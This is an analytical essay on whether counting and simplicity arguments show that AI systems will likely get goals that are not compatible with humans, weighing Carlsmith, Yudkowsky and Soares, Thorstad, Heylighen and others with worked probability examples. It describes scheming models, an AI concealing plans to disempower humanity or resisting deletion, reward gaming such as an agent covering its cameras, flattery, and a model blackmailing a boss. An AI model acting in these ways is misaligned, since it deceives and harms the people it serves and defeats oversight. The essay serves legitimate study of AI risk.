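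They also object to the principle of indifference. If we describe the possible outcomes as "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives every event a probability of 50%. The philosopher Michael Huemer would avoid such results by applying the principle only to whatever explains the other variables. If an AI stored its goal in a separate slot, and the goal explained its behaviour, we could spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours. The parody is about behaviours, so it would no longer apply.

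Belrose and Pope deny that AI systems will have goal slots. They expect a system to learn many habits suited to different situations, and they think a "goal" is only our summary of those habits. Belrose later explained that this argument was a fallback for readers who still accept some form of indifference. Even if AI systems did have goal slots, Huemer's restriction wouldn't make the random-draw argument work, because we would still have to decide whether to spread probability evenly over weights or over spending.

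### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith admits his argument is not rigorous, and prefers a version he calls "hazy". There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming, so without some reason to think training avoids them, we should take the possibility seriously. In reply to Belrose and Pope, he gives an example in which all we know about Bob is that he went to a restaurant on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Carlsmith thinks we should put a "hefty" probability on Bob having gone to a Chinese restaurant. Counting each restaurant equally would give 1,000 out of 1,101, or about 91%.

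Suppose we then learn that Bob spent another day playing golf, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting would have misled us about that day, but this tells us little about where he eats. Carlsmith argues similarly that the absence of overfitting shows that training favours networks with some property, but we need to know what that property is before we can tell whether schemers have it. If it is simplicity, for example, training might favour schemers.

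This is a good answer to the claim that the overfitting result makes scheming unlikely. The restaurant example is weaker as a defence of counting, because the number of restaurants is evidence about Bob. A city has a thousand Chinese restaurants because many people there like Chinese food, which makes it more likely that Bob does. The number of possible paperclip-like goals doesn't depend on what engineers or training methods favour, so it isn't the same kind of evidence of what they favour.

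Carlsmith has another example without this flaw. If we know only that one of a town's thousand people is a murderer, it seems reasonable to start by giving each person a probability of about one in a thousand of being the murderer. He asks what principle Belrose and Pope would use instead, which is a fair question, since most of us would reason this way. But a town is already divided into people we can easily count, while with goals we first have to decide what counts as one goal.

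*Counting arguments in ai safety* suggests that perhaps we shouldn't assign a single probability when we know so little about how a process works. The commenter who thought friendly goals were rare proposed a bet as a test. You win a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone and pay one cent if it does, assuming the outcome doesn't otherwise affect you. The commenter argued, correctly, that anyone who takes the bet must have some probability in mind, but taking it shows only that they put the chance of survival above about one in 100 billion. The author replied that they would bet at extreme odds but not at near-even odds, which amounts to having a range of probabilities instead of one.

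### Giving simpler goals more weight

Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay thought the parody defeats only a crude way of counting. One pointed out that many settings of a network's parameters produce the same function, and that simpler functions have more settings. If we count settings instead of functions, the functions that generalise can be the likely ones.

The reason is easiest to see with computer programs. Suppose that a program is a string of 1,000 bits that starts with a description of a goal, and that the computer ignores the rest. A goal that takes 100 bits to describe leaves 900 bits free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs have it, while 2⁸¹⁰ programs have a goal that takes 190 bits. If all programs are equally likely, the second goal is 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷) times less likely than the first. Counting programs therefore halves a goal's probability for every extra bit in its description.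 With a suitable code for the descriptions, the probabilities add up to 1 even when there are infinitely many goals.

This measure predicts that networks will learn to add, because the rule for addition is much shorter than a table of arbitrary answers. It might still make unwanted goals likely. The commenter who called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin" compared a long list of goals, starting with aardvarks and abacuses, with the single goal of helpfulness. A program that takes its goal from whatever stray bits are in memory doesn't have to specify one, so it is shorter than a program that specifies helpfulness, and nearly all the goals it could end up with are unwanted.

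But the length of a description depends on the language. "Make people happy" is short in English because English speakers already know what people are and what happiness is like. In a language whose only words are for the positions of atoms, the same goal would fill many volumes, while "put every atom in a cubic grid" would stay fairly short. The commenter's comparison assumes a language in which "helpfulness" makes a description longer.

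A theorem in computer science limits the effect of changing languages, but the limit is too loose to help here. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of the same thing differ in length by at most the length of a program that translates between them. If the translator in each direction takes c bits, a 90-bit gap between the description lengths of two goals can shrink to 90 − 2c in the other language. If c exceeds 45, the goal that was 2⁹⁰ times less likely may become the more likely one, and real translators are usually much longer than 45 bits.

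Belrose and Pope note that we can always define an efficient language as one that gives short descriptions to likely things. Simple things are then likely, but only because we had to know which things were likely before we could choose the language. If we choose the language for some other reason, we need evidence that training favours things with short descriptions in that language.

To test how far this worry goes, a commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* imagined AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, whose goal was set by a random string of bits, with shorter strings more likely. The commenter would have bet at odds of almost a million to one that the resulting agent wouldn't want to spend its time making anime characters. The post's author doubted that there was a single correct way to encode goals, and therefore that the question had a definite answer, but admitted that some encodings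 look stranger than others and agreed with the general point.

Any one oddly specific goal seems to get very little probability unless we choose the language to suit it. But H is a set of goals, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the goals in it. Showing that a full description of human values is long isn't enough to show that this sum is small.

### How far a building process can depart from the measure

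The random-draw argument doesn't need real systems to be exact draws from m. It needs them not to be too different, and we can say how different is too different. Let P be the goal distribution and suppose that, for some number K:

P(S) ≤ K × m(S), for every set S of goals

In words, the building process makes no set of goals more than K times as likely as the reference measure does. Since H is one of those sets:

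P(H) ≤ K × m(H)

Suppose H has a share of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If K is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, the chance of a human-compatible goal is at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The argument would then succeed even if nobody draws goals at random. If K is 2²⁰, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because every probability is at most 1.

Some ways of building AI would have a small K. Suppose an engineer can only produce machines with goals drawn from m, but makes 1,024 of them and keeps the one that does best in her tests. Even if her tests are perfect, the chance that this machine has a human-compatible goal is at most the chance that any of the 1,024 does, which is at most 1,024 × 2⁻²⁰, or just under 0.1%. If building AI were like this, pessimism would be reasonable.

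But if an engineer could give a system a human-compatible goal 98% of the time, K would be at least 0.98 × 2²⁰, or about a million. So we can't assume that K is well below a million without assuming that no such engineer exists, and whether one exists is what we were trying to find out.

Ordinary machine learning can have a far larger K, at least with a crude measure. In the addition example, suppose m spreads probability evenly over all the functions that get the 992 training sums right. If training produces, even half the time, a network that gets most of the other sums right, K must be greater than 10 to the power 184,000,000. The training method favoured regular patterns and the right answers follow one, so nobody had to specify them one at a time.

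A simplicity-weighted measure would give a much smaller K for addition, so K isn't always astronomically large. But the result does mean that a small share on its own is weak evidence. This seems to be accepted by the commenter who defended counting, who put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, and suggested that learning from a large body of text might raise this to about 20% and further training to perhaps 50%. These were only the first numbers that came to mind, but taken literally they imply a K of at least 5 × 10⁹⁹⁹⁸. The commenter said that almost all the work is in finding out how training changes the odds.

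When K is large, the inequality supports neither side, because the process might be concentrating on good goals or on bad ones. An AI company that always produced paperclip maximisers would have an enormous K but would never produce a human-compatible goal.

The post's author answered the commenter with an example from biology. Of all the DNA that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, the author suggested, hardly any would produce legs, because most of these organisms would be blobs of brain or something similar. But it isn't hard to find a selection process that regularly produces legs. We don't know how hard it is to find one that regularly produces systems that won't kill us, which is a reason to be uncertain. The author accepted that counting gives some evidence, but less the further it is from how people actually train AI systems.

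### The loaded die and the distant planet

Some defenders of counting agree that nobody will draw an AI's goal at random, but still think the size of the range is a good guide when we know nothing better. One of them, in an online discussion of how the classic arguments about AI risk apply to machine learning, asked readers to imagine a game with a strange, many-sided die covered in symbols. At first you think that something bad happens if one particular symbol comes up. Then you learn that something bad happens unless one particular symbol comes up. The defender argued that you should now expect the bad result, even though you know the die is loaded.

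The critic, who had written the post under discussion, objected to the claim that "the vast majority" of goals lead to disaster. This is much bolder than Bostrom's statement that a "wide range" of goals would lead an agent to seek things like resources and self-preservation, though the critic admitted in a parallel thread that Bostrom also writes "almost all" just before that statement. Bounded goals, which an agent can finish without controlling everything else, might not lead to disaster.

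The defender answered that people had tried hard to think of safe goals for a superintelligence and had failed. Even "put this strawberry on that plate, then do nothing else" seemed to go wrong once somebody worked out the details. The critic thought this showed only that we can't write the goal as a simple formula that a machine could safely maximise. People put strawberries on plates all the time without catastrophe, and nobody knows how to write a formula for their goals either.

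The defender suggested that a person who does what she is told with a strawberry is safe because she shares our values or lacks power, not because her goals are bounded. Suppose you woke up in a giant robot's body on another planet, where some rather stupid aliens ordered you to put a berry on a plate. You could easily overpower them and use their computers to rescue your friends on Earth, so you wouldn't put the berry on the plate.

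The example shows that an agent with many other desires may ignore an order, but not that an agent whose only desire was to move the berry would do anything terrible. The critic thought the claim about "the vast majority" was circular, since it assumed that goals are unbounded by default and concluded that bounded ones are rare. The defender disagreed but admitted that the critic might be right. Until somebody settles that question, even the premise that H is tiny is in doubt.

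The other dispute was about the loading of the die. The critic said that the process of building things selects only a small part of what is possible, and borrowed an example about cars. Almost all the ways of putting a car together would leave it without a steering wheel, but we can infer little from that about the cars people build. The defender replied that the die was loaded to allow for this.

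The defender has a point, which some arithmetic makes clearer. Suppose that the die has 100 sides and only one safe symbol, and that the maker has loaded it so that one side comes up 90% of the time and the other 99 share the remaining 10%. If we have no idea which side the maker favoured, the chance of the safe symbol is:

(1/100) × 0.9 + (99/100) × (0.1/99) = 0.01

The loading makes K equal to 90, so the inequality shows only that the chance of the safe symbol is at most 90%. But we do not know which way the die is loaded, so our probability for that symbol is still 1%, the same as for a fair die. A defender of counting can therefore accept that building AI is nothing like a random draw and still expect a bad result, provided we have no reason to think the process favours good goals.

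That proviso fails if the maker may have wanted the safe symbol to come up. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the maker loaded the die towards it, and an 80% chance that the loading had nothing to do with safety. The chance of the safe symbol is now:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188

A modest suspicion about the maker's intentions raises the chance from 1% to about 19%, although the die still has the same number of bad symbols.

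The defender's other analogy was the farthest Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way. We can be very confident that it doesn't look just like Earth, because that is a tiny fraction of the ways a planet could look. It hardly matters that planets don't form at random, or that the only Earth-sized planet we knew well at first looks like Earth. The defender concluded that the burden of proof is on anyone who says that AI will be fine by default. But nobody is trying to make the distant planet look like Earth, whereas AI developers try to give their systems the goals they want.

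The critic and the defender mainly disagree about how much the makers' efforts help. The critic pointed to the history of technology, in which we mostly "build things that do what we want". The defender called this "reference class tennis", where each side picks the comparison that suits it. We could instead compare AI to a new invasive species, which tends to displace existing ones, or to the side effects of new technologies. The defender said that nobody doubts a paperclip-making AI would make paperclips, and that the danger is in what else it would do. In the die example, the critic would put the 20% much higher and the defender might put it lower. At 90%, the chance of the safe symbol is about 81%, and at 1% it is about 2%. The right figure depends on the maker, so we can't find it by counting the sides of the die.

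## Assigning probabilities to goals from how systems are built

In the example of the loaded die, a 20% suspicion about what the maker wanted raised the chance of a safe result from 1% to about 19%. AI systems also have makers, and we know a good deal about what these developers want, which methods they use and how those methods go wrong. This knowledge is evidence about the goal distribution of the systems they build.

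Developers use more than one method, so a forecast for AI in general is an average. Suppose that method 1 produces a share w₁ of all highly capable systems, and that a system built by it has a human-compatible goal with probability h₁, and so on for the other methods. Then:

P(H) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ...

If 80% of systems come from a method that works nine times in ten, and 20% from a method that works four times in ten, P(H) is 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.8. The number of possible goals doesn't appear in this calculation. It would matter if some method were so haphazard that its results resembled a random draw from all possible goals, but we would have to learn that by studying the method.

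Bostrom already reasoned this way when he suggested predicting a machine's goal from what its designers want, or from the motives of a person whose brain engineers have copied. The first prediction holds only if the designers can make the machine stably pursue the goal they set. The second depends on the person's motives surviving, and Bostrom warned that copying the brain, or later making the copy superintelligent, could easily corrupt them. Suppose that 95 in 100 volunteers would be safe with vastly greater powers, and that copying and enhancement preserve a person's motives nine times in ten. Then about 86% of the copies would be safe because they inherited safe motives. Bostrom gives no such figures, but we would need estimates of both rates to put a probability on the second prediction.

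Armstrong makes the same point about developers. The first AIs will come from a specific team with specific methods and goals. The team might train its system by having it interact with people or by teaching it ethical principles. It may fail to instil the goal it chose, or it may instil that goal exactly and then find that it wanted something else, as programmers often do. Because the team will be aiming at a narrow target, Armstrong thinks the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence won't supply good goals for them. The warning may make a team more careful, and so change which goals are likely, but we can't infer from it how often careful teams succeed.

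### Whether simple goals are easier to install

Bostrom's premise that it is easier to build a machine that only calculates pi than one with human-like values matters most in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, where he asks whether doom is the default outcome. He argues that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that it may have a simple goal like calculating pi unless people make a special effort. Such a machine would still have reason to acquire resources, and people might be in its way.

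A goal that is easy to install is likely only if developers choose it or if failed attempts at harder goals tend to produce it. Bostrom has a reason to expect some developers to choose it, because a programmer who only wants to get a machine working might not care what its goal is. But most developers do care. Suppose that 2 in 100 teams try to build a machine that calculates pi and succeed 99% of the time, while the other 98 try to give their machines a humane goal and succeed 30% of the time. About 2% of the resulting machines calculate pi, about 29% have the humane goal, and the remaining 69% come almost entirely from failed attempts at the humane goal. If half of those failures are harmless, about 64% of all the machines are safe. If only one in a hundred is harmless, about 30% are. So the forecast depends mostly on which goals the failed attempts produce, which we can't learn by comparing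 how easy pi and humane goals are to install.

Bostrom could reply that when designers fail to give a machine the goal they intended, it will end up with a simple one, because simple goals are easier for a machine to learn. He also says a machine might simplify its own goal, since it has a reason to delete any part that would affect its decisions too rarely to justify the storage it uses. Both suggestions are plausible for some designs, but we would need to know how common those designs are.

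Armstrong writes that human goals are the easiest for us to understand, and "hence the easiest to try and implement in AI", which seems to contradict Bostrom's ease premise. He also expects engineers to base their designs on human minds, since these are the only working examples of general intelligence. His remark is compatible with the premise if Bostrom means that a goal is easy when a programmer can write it as a short formula, and Armstrong means that it is easy when a developer can recognise it and show examples. Kindness, for instance, is fairly easy to recognise and illustrate but hard to write as a formula.

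A goal like making paperclips isn't very easy even in the first sense, because the programmer would have to decide whether to count a bent piece of wire, a paperclip the size of a bus, or a perfect paperclip that holds no paper because it is buried in a heap. Calculating pi is unusual because a short program can check each digit exactly.

A further difficulty with pi is that a goal is dangerous only in a capable machine, so we need to know how easy it is to build one that both has the goal of calculating pi and can outwit humanity. If engineers rewarded a system only for correct digits, it would at best learn a method of calculating them. It would have no reason to learn chemistry or how to deceive people, since neither would earn a reward. The engineers would have to train it on other things to give it other abilities, and then replace whatever goals it had picked up in that training. The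 ease premise is most convincing for a machine that stores its goal separately, so that a programmer can type in a formula once the problem of making the machine intelligent has been solved.

### Goals that developers can put into words

Today's language models first learn to predict human writing, and developers then train them further with feedback. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that these models had weakened a traditional reason for pessimism, which was that earlier writers expected human values to be very hard to specify. Yudkowsky, for example, had imagined a machine that was supposed to make people happy, measured happiness by counting smiles, and filled the universe with tiny smiling faces. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, could already judge whether an outcome was good about as well as an ordinary person could. Developers could consult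 it whenever they liked, so they had something close to the specification that was supposed to be hard to write.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a capable AI would know what people value. He thinks the hard part is getting an AI to pursue those values. Barnett answered that people could now obtain a usable statement of human values well before anyone built a superintelligence, and he thought some of the earlier writing had treated getting one as a major obstacle. He said he wasn't claiming that GPT-4 cared about anything.

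Much of their dispute was about what people had meant years before, but a forecast can use both points. Let u be the chance that developers can state a human-compatible target correctly, and v the chance that training makes a system pursue the target they state. The chance that they succeed is u × v. Suppose language models raise u from 20% to 90%. If v is 50%, the chance of success rises from 10% to 45%. If v is 2%, it rises from 0.4% to 1.8%. Barnett's evidence is about u, so how much it should reassure us depends on v.

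A model that judges ordinary outcomes well can still be a poor target for training. Suppose a model's judgements agree with ours in 99 of every 100 ordinary cases, and developers reward a second system for outcomes the model approves of. Those include any outcomes the model wrongly approves of, so training may lead the second system towards the remaining 1%. Heylighen describes the same problem in schools and universities. Teachers who want high exam scores teach to the test, and researchers judged by their number of publications divide their results into more papers. He thinks that the harder people try to raise one measure, the more likely they are to raise it without improving what it was meant to measure.

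In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad returns to the question of whether models understand what we want. He discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an AI that has to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligence with that aim. When he asked whether it would infect everyone, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

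This is good evidence that such a model would not misunderstand the request as Russell's machine does. It is weak evidence about what the model would pursue. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model has good goals and that it knows what we value but doesn't care, and that the first kind would refuse 99% of the time and the second 95% of the time, because refusing is what people want to hear. After a refusal, the chance that its goals are good is:

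0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51

Thorstad himself accepts that an agent wanting to disempower humanity would have no reason to reveal its plans. To learn more, we would need situations where the two kinds of model are likely to behave differently.

### Whether abilities and goals have separate sources

Some arguments about risk assume that making a system more intelligent and giving it good goals are separate processes that hardly affect each other, so that engineers will do the first while somebody else works out the second. Ben Garfinkel named this assumption the process orthogonality thesis. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is Lempel's interview with Garfinkel, who was then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Garfinkel accepts Bostrom's thesis about possible agents, but he thinks that in real projects the two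 processes are usually intertwined.

Garfinkel's first example is the thermostat, which contains a metal strip that changes shape with the temperature and cuts off the current when the room is warm enough. Fitting the strip makes the device act as if it wanted a steady temperature and also makes it able to keep one. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had rules for searching through moves and responding to positions, and these made it both try to win and play well. OpenAI Five learned the video game *Dota 2* through rewards. Garfinkel says that such systems begin by acting almost at random, so it isn't useful to describe them as having a goal, and that feedback gradually makes them both purposeful and skilful. Similarly, the human brain did not evolve through one set of genes for intelligence and another for motives.

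Garfinkel considers a house-cleaning robot. If its developers reward it only for reducing dust, it may throw out valuable objects because they are dusty, or tear open a sofa cushion to get at the dust inside. Adding rules about what to throw away doesn't help much, because nobody can write down every distinction that a human cleaner makes. To make a robot that anyone would buy, developers will have to find better ways of conveying what they want, such as letting it learn from people's feedback or from watching someone clean. Garfinkel infers that progress on giving machines the right goals limits progress on making useful machines, and therefore that we shouldn't assume superintelligence will arrive on a fixed date whether or not anybody knows how to give it a goal.

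The Deep Blue example drew two objections. The first is that most of the progress behind Deep Blue came from general advances in computing, and that its designers added the system for evaluating positions later. Garfinkel accepts that better hardware helps people build many kinds of capable system, but says that each new system's goals and abilities still take shape together. He also concedes that inserting a minus sign somewhere in Deep Blue's program might produce a machine that tries to lose, though probably one worse at losing than Deep Blue was at winning. The second objection is that only Deep Blue's intermediate aims changed as its designers improved it, while its final goal was always to win. Garfinkel doubts that this distinction is sharp in real systems. He thinks "goal" is a loose summary of what a system does, and that there is likewise no exact list of the things a cat ultimately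 wants.

The critic in the dispute over the loaded die had proposed a more precise version of Garfinkel's idea. Process orthogonality is true of a method of building AI if one subprocess makes the system intelligent, another gives it goals, and we could greatly change the result of either without much affecting how well the other works. The two subprocesses may run at the same time. Process orthogonality can be true of some methods and false of others.

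| Way of building a system | Does process orthogonality hold? |
|---|---|
| A general search program that scores possible outcomes | Yes. Reversing the scores gives a program that is good at losing. |
| Deep Blue | Only partly. Many of its rules of thumb are about winning at chess. |
| Training on a single task from the start | Mostly no. A very simple task teaches few abilities, and limited data can't teach some goals. |
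| Learning from a huge body of text, then training on goals | Perhaps mostly yes, depending on how much the first stage shapes goals. |
| A planner with a separate model that scores its plans | Perhaps. But the scoring model has to understand the planner's plans, which is a reason to train the two together. |

If process orthogonality is false, that may be bad news. The critic pointed out that whether it is depends on which goals the most effective training produces, and predicted that agents trained on hard tasks in complicated environments would come to want survival, resources and power for their own sake, because agents that want these things do better in training. If so, the link between abilities and goals would resemble the "worse with capability" case, in which highly capable systems usually have bad goals. The critic attached conditions to this prediction, noting for example that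 training environments differ from the real world and may reward quite different things.

A safety researcher who commented on the critic's post agreed that the strong version is false, since training won't produce a system whose goal makes it perform badly in training. But the researcher thought a system's abilities could still improve faster than its goals. One of Thorstad's examples shows how. Researchers trained an agent in a game to open chests with keys. When they put it in surroundings with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. It could still navigate and pick things up, so its abilities had carried over even though the intended goal had not. In a powerful system, this failure would be much more dangerous than losing both, which would leave the agent wandering about uselessly.

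Garfinkel also described how his own argument could fail, using Christiano's example of an AI that plans cities. Developers might get far enough to produce a system that seems to do roughly what a human planner would do, but not far enough to give it the right goals, and nobody would notice because the effects of a city plan are so complicated. He calls this an "unhappy valley". Suppose developers produce 1,000 candidate planners, of which 100 have good goals, 600 are obviously bad and 300 are subtly bad. Because nobody wants a useless city planner, developers would throw out the 600 but keep the 300, which raises the share of good planners from 10% to 25%. If better tests also catch two-thirds of the subtly bad ones, the share rises to 50%.

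He mentions one other way it could fail. The developers of a robot that tears up sofas would stop and fix it, but someone who wanted destruction might carry on. In the formula at the start, this person corresponds to a method with a small w and an h near zero.

### What almost every feasible method would produce

Yudkowsky's entry on Arbital describes two claims about the methods people could actually use to build AI. Implementation dependence is the claim that some of these methods lead to AI systems that share our values and others don't. Pragmatic inevitability is the claim that almost all of them lead to the same goal. Yudkowsky says that futurists who remark in passing that AIs will "want" something are usually relying on pragmatic inevitability, and that implementation dependence refutes them.

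But the two claims are compatible, because pragmatic inevitability covers only "almost all" methods. Suppose there are 100 feasible methods, of which 97 lead to an AI that wants only to survive and 3 lead to one that shares our values. Both claims are then true, though a futurist would be wrong to say that every AI will want only to survive.

Neither claim gives us P(H), because the formula weights each method by how many systems people build with it. If developers picked among the 100 methods at random, about 3% of systems would share our values. If they knew which three methods worked and used them for nine systems in ten, 90% would. If those three methods were slow and expensive, and developers used them for only one system in a hundred, 1% would. Pragmatic inevitability is more alarming than the orthogonality thesis because it concerns what people could do, but a forecast also depends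 on what developers know and can afford.

Yudkowsky calls implementation dependence the core of the policy argument that solving the problem of giving AI our values is both necessary and possible. It supports that conclusion well, because if some feasible methods lead to good goals and others don't, developers have a reason to find out which ones do, whether that is 3 in 100 methods or 97 in 100.

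### The argument that training misses its target

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that h is very low for every method now in use. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this won't reliably make the AI want what the engineers were training for.

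Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. It gave us a taste for sugar, which was a good sign of energy in food, and we later made sweeteners that taste of sugar but provide almost no energy. It gave us sexual desire, and we invented contraception. Someone who knew only what evolution was selecting for could hardly have predicted either invention. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to acquire similarly odd desires and, once it is powerful enough, to satisfy them in ways its makers never saw in training. They think people would have little place in the world it created.

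Heylighen's account of evolution supports part of this. He treats our tastes and feelings as internal substitutes for natural selection, and acknowledges that they can mislead, as when an animal eats a sweet but poisonous fruit. He adds that natural selection removes organisms that make such mistakes systematically. But it can do so only after the mistake has become common, and sweeteners are recent. So his reply works best for systems that stay in the kind of environment that shaped them. A powerful AI might not, because it would be changing the world around it.

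The analogy with evolution is good evidence that a trained agent's goals can differ from what the training rewarded, but much weaker evidence about how bad the difference will be. Developers can test a system, change its training and try again, whereas no one monitored human evolution and adjusted our genes when a trait like the sweet tooth appeared. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this won't be enough, because the method has to work on the first AI powerful enough to resist correction, and developers can practise only on weaker ones. That is a serious difficulty, but how serious depends on how often a fix that works on weaker systems fails on stronger ones. Developers who had fixed their weaker systems would usually succeed if such fixes failed one time in ten, but would almost always fail if the rate were 99 in 100. The analogy doesn't help us estimate this rate, because evolution involved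 no such fixes.

Similarly, being unable to predict what an AI will want doesn't show that it will almost certainly want something bad, even if most goals are bad. That conclusion relies on the random-draw argument again, so it requires that training favour human-compatible goals no more than a reference measure does, or not enough more to matter. Yudkowsky and Soares need this to be true of training on human text and human feedback. They have reasons for thinking it is, but no estimate of the probability based on observing how often training goes badly wrong.

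### The argument that misses become smaller

Thorstad agrees that training will often miss the intended goal, but he objects that a miss need not be a disaster. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would have a flawed goal, but nobody would fear it. He thinks a flaw could lead to catastrophe only if it were something like putting far too little weight on the harm of disempowering humanity, or valuing some other goal so much that achieving it could outweigh that harm.

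If the goal that developers intend is human-compatible, his point has a simple form:

P(bad goal) = P(miss) × P(disastrous, given a miss)

Suppose that 90% of systems end up with a goal somewhat different from the intended one. If 1% of those differences are disastrous, the chance of a disastrous goal is 0.9%. If 99% are, it is 89%. Thorstad could therefore agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how often goals differ from the intended ones, and their forecasts could still differ by a factor of about a hundred. Many of the familiar examples of training gone wrong are evidence only about how often goals differ, not about how often the differences are disastrous. One agent was supposed to keep tomatoes watered but was scored on how few dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was rewarded for harvesting trees. It learned to chop as fast as possible in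 a place with plenty of trees, and went on to cause deforestation elsewhere.

Thorstad also claims that systems misgeneralise less often, and in fewer ways, as they become more capable and learn from more varied situations. He thinks the same is true of people. (Misgeneralisation is what happened to the agent with the keys, whose behaviour in training didn't carry over as intended to new situations.) If he is right, P(bad goal) would fall with capability, as in the "better with capability" case. In support, he argues that current language models can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore the chests, that the known failures are nowhere near severe enough, and that many of them involve very simple systems.

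These are reasons to expect some improvement, but none of them measures how fast it happens. To do that, someone would have to compare more and less capable systems in unfamiliar situations and count the failures. A model that can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake has the knowledge to avoid it, but people often do things they know are mistakes. The comparison with humans is of limited help because Thorstad doesn't say how much human misgeneralisation narrows with ability or experience. And we would expect to have seen no severe examples if the systems so far have been too weak to do severe harm, whatever their goals.

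Even a rapid fall in the failure rate might not be enough. Suppose a simple system fails in one in 100 unfamiliar situations and meets 1,000 of them, while a capable system fails in one in 10,000 but meets a million because people use it everywhere. The simple system fails 10 times. The capable system fails 100 times, despite a failure rate 100 times lower, and may do more damage each time. So Thorstad, who claims that failures become rarer, also needs to claim that the rate of severe failures falls faster than the opportunities for them increase. His main argument, that people who predict catastrophe haven't shown that the failures will be severe, is stronger because it doesn't depend on how quickly failures become rarer.

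### The argument that text brings its values with it

In his August 2026 paper, Heylighen goes further than Thorstad and denies that intelligence and values separate at all in language models. A model finishes the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with words like "morally wrong" because those are the words people tend to write. It learned human knowledge and human judgements of right and wrong in the same way from the same texts, so he thinks that as models gain more knowledge, they will also acquire those moral judgements. For these systems, he is rejecting process orthogonality, understood as the claim that abilities and goals come from different sources.

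He applies this to the paperclip maximiser. If we asked a very intelligent language model to design a system for making as many paperclips as possible, it might propose new materials and molecular techniques. But he says the probability that it would propose using human flesh "is zero", because the idea is so far from anything in the texts that it would never be a plausible next step.

That figure can't be exact. A language model typically gives a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next, and the probabilities of strange continuations are small but not zero. Heylighen himself allows an exception, since the model may have read commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment. A very small probability would be reassuring for a single answer, but if the chance were one in a billion per answer, a service that gave a billion answers a day would make such a proposal about once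 a day. Most people would ignore it, so the number that matters is the chance that a system both arrives at a harmful plan and acts on it, which Heylighen doesn't estimate.

He also assumes that the writing models learn from is mostly well behaved, since authors usually express views that their readers find acceptable. That is probably right on average. But people also write crime novels and histories of poisonings and coups, and Armstrong's catalogue of human motives includes serial killers and the crowds who once enjoyed public executions. A model that learns from all of this learns to continue both a villain's speech and a saint's. Which one it continues depends on the preceding text and on the later training developers use to make one more likely.

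Heylighen offers a separate reason for optimism, which is that developers and markets select AI systems for being useful. Evolution made living things selfish because they had to compete for resources. AI systems have no such history, and he sees no reason why they should want to dominate us. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects AI to have human ambitions just because it talks like a human. It doesn't apply to the critic's prediction, in which the desire for resources comes from the tasks in training rather than from a struggle to survive. Selecting for usefulness also may not produce systems that are good for the user. As Heylighen notes, it has made models inclined to flatter people, and some users have become paranoid or killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged their beliefs.

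Heylighen still considers harmful behaviour a problem. A model trying to help someone who is about to lose their job might look for incriminating information about the boss and use it for blackmail. He expects developers to prevent this with further training. But if further training is needed, then learning from human text isn't enough to make harmful steps too implausible for a model to take.

The example also shows where his argument is weakest, because it concerns systems that choose each step for its plausibility, given what people write. Rewarding a system for results, such as winning a game or passing a test, makes it more likely to take steps that lead to those results, whether or not a human author would have written them. Heylighen warns that forcing a model to maximise one measure would create exactly the loopholes that worry people. But he argues that the model would also become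 less flexible and less intelligent, making it "astronomically unlikely" that it could carry out the plans needed to exterminate us. He supports this with the frame problem, but that stops only an agent that examines every possibility, and he doesn't estimate how hard such plans would be for an agent that used shortcuts.

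## Estimating from trained models whether capability and goals go together

Heylighen expects language models to pick up good values along with their knowledge, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to almost always produce goals other than the intended ones. Both forecasts are about what training produces, so trained models are evidence about them. Ideally, we would measure how likely each kind of goal is at each level of capability, for one way of building AI.

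Suppose a company uses one method to build 100 small systems and 100 large ones, and 80 of the small ones and 95 of the large ones have human-compatible goals. That difference would be evidence against independence for that method. The 95 to 5 split among the large systems would be an estimate of the goal distribution at that size. The five exceptions would show that a system of that size can lack human-compatible goals, which is evidence for the possibility reading. Real evidence rarely bears on all three claims, so we have to ask which of them each result supports.

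Frontier models cost far too much for a company to build 100 of each. A more basic difficulty is that nobody can look up a model's final goal.

### Inferring a final goal from behaviour

Researchers infer a language model's goal from its behavior, because the model doesn't store the goal in a labelled place that a programmer could read. Usually several goals would explain the same behavior.

A model's final goals are hard to infer from its behavior, partly because it may pursue something only as a means. A model that stops somebody deleting it may value its own survival, or it may only be trying to finish its task. To tell these apart, we would need to see what it does when surviving no longer helps with the task.

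A model may also be playing a part that its prompt suggests. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was given eight examples of harmful answers about finance and then asked 64 questions. When the examples appeared as demonstrations of how to answer, 32.4% of the scorable replies were misaligned, compared with 0.7% when the same text appeared as documents. With examples about sport, the figures were 33.8% and 1.0%. The model was the same in both conditions, so if it had a fixed final goal, the layout of the prompt did not change it. Someone who saw only one layout would get a misleading idea of how the model generally behaves.

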